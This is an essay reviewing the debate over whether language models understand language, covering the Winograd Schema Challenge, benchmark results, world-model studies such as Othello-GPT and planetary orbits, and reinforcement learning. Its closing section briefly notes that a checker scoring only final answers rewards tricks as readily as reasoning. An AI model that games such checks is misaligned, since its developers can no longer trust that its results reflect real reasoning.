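Sutskever's argument works for perfect prediction, but real models are imperfect. In a novel of 80,000 words, the criminal's name is a single word. A model that picks at random among five suspects loses almost nothing in its average score, so training puts little pressure on it to solve the murder. It could also learn that the culprit is usually the person the reader least suspects, which Levesque would call a cheap trick. Sutskever has shown that training on text rewards understanding, but only tests can show how much understanding a given model acquires.

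Geoffrey Hinton's example is more modest, but it is real. *Geoffrey Hinton Interview with On the Media* (Ben, 2023) reports his account of asking ChatGPT for a passage about a lost sock in the style of the Declaration of Independence. ChatGPT wrote that socks are endowed with inalienable rights "by their manufacturer", replacing the Declaration's "Creator" with the equivalent for a sock. Hinton calls this intuitive thinking by analogy, and contrasts it with symbolic AI in general, not with Levesque in particular. Ben, a data scientist, is unconvinced that relating words to each other amounts to understanding them. The passage is good evidence that the model can do more than copy, but Hinton picked out this one success, just as Marcus and Davis picked out failures.

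Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, raise a harder question for the sceptics: if an enormous system of correlations gave a model abilities equivalent to human understanding, would it still make sense to call those correlations shortcuts? Levesque should probably answer no, as long as the abilities held up on new cases, where shortcuts fail. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 51 per cent of 480 language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

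Sutskever has since become more doubtful about scale. Even in 2023 he expected the system that reached general intelligence to combine today's methods with older ideas. When Patel interviewed him again in November 2025, he described his new firm as "squarely an age of research company". According to Ojha's *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, Sutskever thinks that pure scaling now brings diminishing returns, and that models lack something that lets a teenager learn to drive in ten hours. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a forum post, argues that these remarks undermine the case for reaching general intelligence by scaling language models. Perhaps they do, but Sutskever can doubt that scaling language models will reach general intelligence and still think that good prediction takes understanding.

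### Aaronson and Pinker

In June 2022 Scott Aaronson, whose calculation about lookup tables supports Levesque against Searle, debated scaling with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Both were responding to Marcus and Davis, and neither discussed Levesque. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker distinguishes whether people think the way GPT-3 does from whether enlarging such models is the way to build better AI. He is confident that people do not think that way. GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, which he puts at 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak pretty well after three years. Children also need people around them. The hearing children of deaf parents, for example, do not learn to talk from radio and television.

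*Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) suggests that the comparison with children still holds. The comparison shows that models learn differently from people, but not that they end up without understanding. Pinker himself says that a machine can match a natural system while working in a different way, as aeroplanes do. He was less reliable on engineering. He doubted that larger models would stop making the blunders that Marcus and Davis had found, and remarked that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, though people soon used its successors for such work.

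Aaronson, though an optimist, agreed that GPT-3 would run with any absurd premise and did not model the world as people do. He said both sides accepted its failings and its achievements but differed over which to emphasize. He disagreed with Pinker about general intelligence, which Pinker considers meaningless because there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Aaronson replied that a computer simulating Einstein's brain a thousand times faster would discover special relativity within hours, and that most of us would call it superintelligent, whether or not we could define the word.

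In a comment under the debate, Davis suggested that a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected relativity and atoms would, if sped up a thousandfold, produce thousands of mediocre papers. This is a good objection to equating speed with genius, but Aaronson had assumed Einstein's talent as well as speed. His thought experiment shows only that a machine could be superintelligent, and he said that whether engineers could build one was an open question. He expected much more clarity by the end of the decade, as people found out whether larger models could represent the outside world, reject absurd premises and produce original proofs. He also noticed that Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander, who had each bet on what AI would do by 2030, gave probabilities much closer together than their rhetoric suggested.

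### Whether a wrong answer counts

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Davis gave it the trophy and suitcase question, leaving out only the word "brown", and it chose the wrong object. The computer scientist Vijay Saraswat objected that this proved nothing, because it was not hard to find a prompt that led to the right answer. In their online exchange, Davis insisted that the challenge is to answer the question as asked, not after "docile humans" have tried a range of prompts. This was also his first attempt, not the result of a search for failures, and he used an example that Levesque had published eleven years earlier.

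Saraswat produced a shorter prompt that put the two versions in the opposite order, and ChatGPT got both right. Davis pointed out that its explanation was nonsense, since it had inferred that the suitcase was too small from the fact that the sentence did not mention the suitcase's size. His complaint is slightly at odds with his position in 2015, when he opposed asking programs to explain their answers, partly because people's own explanations would be poor and partly because he agreed with Turing that what matters is which tasks a program can do.

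Saraswat is not an optimist, though he sounds like one here. He said he had no evidence that ChatGPT had a unified understanding or a theory of the world that it carried between conversations. He thought it responded to cues in each prompt, so he would not say that it gets something wrong or that it "gets something right". Davis found this baffling, because a calculator that adds 12 and 23 and shows 47 is wrong, whatever is going on inside it.

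By Levesque's standard, Davis has the stronger argument, because Levesque's scoring rule heavily penalizes even a few errors. But Saraswat's prompts do matter for the narrower question of whether a model has the relevant knowledge. A model that answers correctly under many wordings and fails under a few probably has the knowledge but uses it unreliably. If it succeeds only when someone leads it to the answer, there is little reason to credit it with the knowledge.

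### Old failures and new ones

Scott Alexander predicted in 2022 that each new GPT would avoid the blunders that Marcus and Davis had found in the last one. In their 2025 essay, Davis and Marcus largely concede this for GPT-3's mistakes. They answer that anyone can fix a single example, "but examples keep rolling in because no robust solution has been found". An optimist can reply that the new examples are rarer and harder to find. The newer mistake about a pendulum's upswing is also subtler than the older one about whether grape juice is deadly.

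Neither side can win this way, because a list of failures does not show how many questions the model got right. A model that fails one question in ten and a model that fails one in ten thousand could both make enough mistakes to fill an essay. Correct answers from later models are ambiguous too, because a famous example is likely to be in their training data, and a right answer may show only that the model has seen it. (Davis thought the trophy question was probably in ChatGPT's training data several times, and the model still got it wrong.) The useful comparison is between failure rates on new questions that someone wrote before seeing how any model would do.

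Alexander also denies that people are as different from language models as the sceptics suppose. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, on Astral Codex Ten, he says that people have messy habits of thought that resemble a model of the world when they work well, and he tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old. He takes Marcus to believe that a system trained on enough data to answer every reasoning problem would still be something like a giant lookup table. If that is Marcus's view, Levesque's adding room is an argument against it.

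Marcus has continued to criticize language models. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), a November post mostly about finance, he writes that they are unreliable and still poor at following instructions. He acknowledges an argument that things are improving, and admits that he was surprised by how long investors' enthusiasm lasted. Unreliability is a much milder criticism than the one he and Davis made in 2020, when they wrote that GPT-3 had "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world.

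## What language models have shown

### The fall of the Winograd Schema Challenge

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recount how quickly programs beat Levesque's test. Six programs entered the only contest, in 2016, and the best got 58 per cent of 60 questions right. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only what the published examples required, and they did no better than chance on new questions. In May 2019 a system built on a language model scored 72.5 per cent on a standard set of 273 schema questions, and that November another scored 90.1 per cent. People mostly score between 92 and 96 per cent on questions of this kind.

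Both systems started from a model trained on a large amount of ordinary text, which their developers then trained further on pronoun questions. For the November system they used WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 schema-like questions written by crowd workers. The designers of the challenge had never meant anyone to train on schemas. But GPT-3 scored 88.3 per cent on the challenge in 2020 without this extra training, although its training text included some of the questions. WinoGrande also soon became less useful as a test, as the best score rose from 79.1 per cent to 91.3 per cent by 2021, close to the 94 per cent that people scored.

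Levesque's own scoring rule, with a penalty of 5 for each error, lowers a model's 90.1 per cent accuracy to a score of about 0.5, and people's 92 to 96 per cent to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, Marcus and Leora Morgenstern but not Levesque, accept that the test has been beaten and admit that this was contrary to their predictions. They conclude that schemas were a poor proxy for common sense. People seem to resolve these pronouns by using what they know about the world, and the designers had assumed that a machine would have to do the same. The skill is also narrow. People can use the fact that a large object won't fit into a small container when they load a van as well as when they read about a trophy, but a system trained on pronoun questions may be unable to use it for anything else.

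The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis about this in an email in February 2011. He expected the challenge to produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without solving the problem of understanding. He thought a prize would attract engineers looking for tricks but would not lead anyone to take up the much larger problem. In 2012, another researcher asked the designers whether passing the test would by itself convince them that a system was intelligent.

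Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, argue that the scores were too high because of lax scoring, leftover cues and knowledge that leaked in from training data. They retrained the November system, which then got 89.7 per cent of single questions right, but both questions right in only 79.4 per cent of pairs. They then deleted the two candidates from the text, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The system still got 40 per cent of the pairs right, against 25 per cent for guessing.

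So the headline score was inflated, but these results don't explain most of it. A system that relied only on the leftover cues would have scored around 40 per cent on the full pairs, compared with the actual 79. Other researchers had already identified 37 questions that simple word associations could answer, and leaving those out only lowered the pair score from 79.4 to 79.1 per cent. The fragments also keep some meaning. Anyone who knows that trophies go into suitcases, and hears that one didn't fit into the other because it was too large, will pick the trophy.

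Elazar and colleagues make a stronger argument, using models that were not trained on schemas. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and had each model choose the missing word, such as "large" or "small". On WinoGrande, the best of six models got 58.7 per cent of single questions right but only 20.8 per cent of pairs, which is worse than guessing. This can happen because a model that prefers the same word in both sentences gets one right and one wrong. However, the same model got 57.6 per cent of pairs right on Levesque's schemas. All six models are also older than GPT-3.

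An optimist can reply that the designers gave up on the test only after machines had passed it, and that their prediction still failed. Levesque and his co-authors had claimed that a contestant would have to work out what was going on to beat chance. So either the 2019 systems had some understanding, or the claim was wrong. In both cases, the next confident claim that some task requires common sense deserves more suspicion.

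### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

According to Levesque's long-tail argument, a system trained on examples should handle familiar cases well and fail on unfamiliar ones. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures with 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

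Much of that fall is probably just arithmetic. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are random, gives four right answers in a row only 89 per cent of the time. The questions are also harder for models than a fair sample of easy questions would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. But the best models solved something in every family when they had four attempts, so they are more unreliable than incapable. Unreliability still counts against them under Brachman and Levesque's definition of common sense.

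Visual perception accounts for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and only 16 of the 544 questions are about commonsense and physical reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found serious weaknesses with images. Before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was added, eight models had three tries at each of 2,876 questions, and all eight failed every time on 461 of them. They did so on 62 per cent of the counting questions. Miscounting objects is a different problem from the one Levesque describes, which is failing to use what one knows, though a self-driving car would need to avoid both.

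People also answer inconsistently. For *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), researchers gave 70 people everyday reasoning questions, such as where Chicago is relative to Ali after Ali faces it and then turns right. When they repeated the questions each person had got wrong, the first and second answers were only moderately consistent. An occasional wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a person or a model lacks understanding.

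In 2024 Marcus and four colleagues reported that language models did worse than people at understanding short statements. In a typical puzzle, Mary kisses Alice and Cleo, and the expected answer to whether Mary was kissed is no. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues repeated the test with 120 people in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025). People who could look back at the statement got 85 per cent right, and those who could not got 73 per cent. GPT-4 got 81 per cent, and a newer OpenAI model, o1, got everything right. In the title of the 2026 journal version, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues changed "as well as humans" to "as well or better than humans".

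Goldberg and colleagues consider 73 per cent the more natural measure of human comprehension, because people mostly reread a sentence when they have failed to understand it. But a model has the statement available while it answers, so 85 per cent is the fairer comparison, and GPT-4 fell short of it. The newer model scored above both figures. The puzzles are a poor test of common sense, though, because 40 per cent of them involve actions that people usually return, such as kissing or greeting. Common sense suggests that someone probably kissed Mary back.

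Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, question whether common sense has single correct answers. They collected 4,407 statements and asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with them and whether most other people would. Twelve of the 21 people who considered the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. A model did well if it agreed with the majority and predicted the majority's view. By this measure, 25 of the 35 models ranked below the median person, and the best ranked above 64.5 per cent of people.

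This is a good reason to distrust tests that score answers against one designer's opinion. It matters less for Winograd schemas, where people nearly always agree with the designers. Nguyen and colleagues also measure something different from what Brachman and Levesque mean by common sense. Agreeing with the majority about a proverb has little to do with working out how to get past a broken traffic light. Flan-T5-XXL, a small and fairly old model, ranked above the much more capable Claude 3 Opus, so the measure may partly reflect how conventional a model's answers are.

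### Looking for a world model

Test scores don't reveal how a model reaches its answers, so some researchers train a model on a world so simple that they know exactly what it should have learned. In the best-known case, Othello-GPT, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network in 2023 to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the state of each square from the network's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Levesque's knowledge representation hypothesis requires structures that an outsider can interpret and that drive behaviour, and these come close, although training produced them and nobody wrote them in.

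In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) object that reading the board from a network doesn't show that the network will use the board for anything new. They prefer to train a model on one task, give it a few examples of another, and see how it generalises. If it has learned how its world works, its answers to the new task should depend on the true state of that world.

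Their main example is planetary motion. Kepler described the shapes of orbits, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that applies far more widely. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it briefly to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

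Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so no model could work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two true forces from each test orbit, which left only the distance to vary. They then searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not involve distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

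The results for Othello were more mixed. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructions often contained errors but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real boards. The networks apparently represented only as much of the board as they needed to predict moves. Yet training on moves also helped with new tasks. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to tell which player had more pieces with 95.6 per cent accuracy, against 75.4 per cent for the same network without that training. It had evidently learned something useful about the board beyond the legal moves.

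Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with planets partly to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the model started with no information about which bins were next to each other. It learned only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it could not work out gravity. Liu and colleagues found that adding data brought sharply diminishing returns, while using far fewer bins helped a great deal.

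They then gave the model continuous coordinates and added noise to its training examples, so that small errors would not build up. It learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. The limit works because, over a short enough interval, a planet's next position depends only on its last two.

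Both camps can cite this result. The model learned the law of gravity from data, but only after the researchers built in the assumption that the recent past is enough to predict what comes next. This is a small example of the help Marcus recommends. The assumption suits planets much better than language, because a language model limited to the last few words could not follow a conversation.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general language models of 2025. They listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting its sun, attached a number to 10 of them, and asked for the missing numbers without saying that the numbers were forces. Anyone who thought of gravity could have filled them in. In the example they print, one number is about 0.0000291 at a squared distance of 728. Multiplying the two gives 0.0212, and dividing 0.0212 by any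 other squared distance gives the number for that position. Most of the models' answers were poor. These models can recite Newton's law, so they failed because they did not recognise that it applied.

### Explanations, advice and timing

Brachman and Levesque argued in 2022 that common sense requires this missing step, which is using the right knowledge at the right moment. They also wanted machines to explain their actions and take advice. Current models do some of these things well.

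Language models can explain almost anything in fluent prose. This is a clear advance on the systems that Kocijan and colleagues described, which could answer Winograd schemas but often could not pick the correct explanation from a list. But Levesque wants systems that have reasons for what they do, and a plausible explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Models also take advice, at least within a conversation. Goldberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the grammar of odd sentences, and then to rate them as professional linguists would. In five of seven cases, its ratings under the second instruction matched the answers that Marcus and his colleagues had proposed. A passenger could probably tell a similar model that a certain traffic light often sticks. The model could act on this advice the following week only if its developers had given it a way to store it.

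Whether a model uses knowledge at the right moment is harder to assess, because most tests make it obvious which knowledge they require. Kelly and colleagues mention computer-checked progress that AI helped to make on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The result is new and could not have been looked up, so it is evidence of reasoning beyond recall. Levesque's side would call it expertise rather than common sense, which in Brachman and Levesque's account comes before slow analysis. Unlike someone working on a well-defined mathematical question, a driver at a stuck traffic light has to work out what the problem is.

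The distinction is reasonable, and Brachman and Levesque made it before this result. It would be more convincing if someone showed that a model this good at mathematics still fails to notice when a simple formula is relevant. The test with the unlabelled forces doesn't show this, because it used older models.

### Learning by trial and error

Levesque mainly criticized systems that find patterns in a fixed collection of examples. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A model tries a problem in mathematics or programming many times, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. The model therefore learns partly from its own attempts, which can include solutions that nobody has written down. Brachman and Levesque's complaint about predicting the future by absorbing the past does not fit this kind of training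 very well. Some of AI's clearest successes have also been on checkable tasks. One is the gold-medal performance at the finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, which Kelly and colleagues contrast with mistakes on easy questions.

The long-tail argument still partly holds, because the problems these models learn from are also a sample, chosen by developers. Developers can easily check a proof or a program, but they have a much harder time checking whether a driver was right to suspect a parade. A checker that looks only at the final answer also rewards a trick as readily as good reasoning. Levesque's criticism therefore applies to these models to the extent that what they learn from checkable problems fails to carry over to everyday ones.

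Brachman and Levesque have little reason to rule out such a carry-over in principle, since they think people get most of their common sense from experience. The evidence so far suggests that the carry-over is uneven. Kelly and colleagues found that, on their own set of easy questions, letting models reason for longer helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures.
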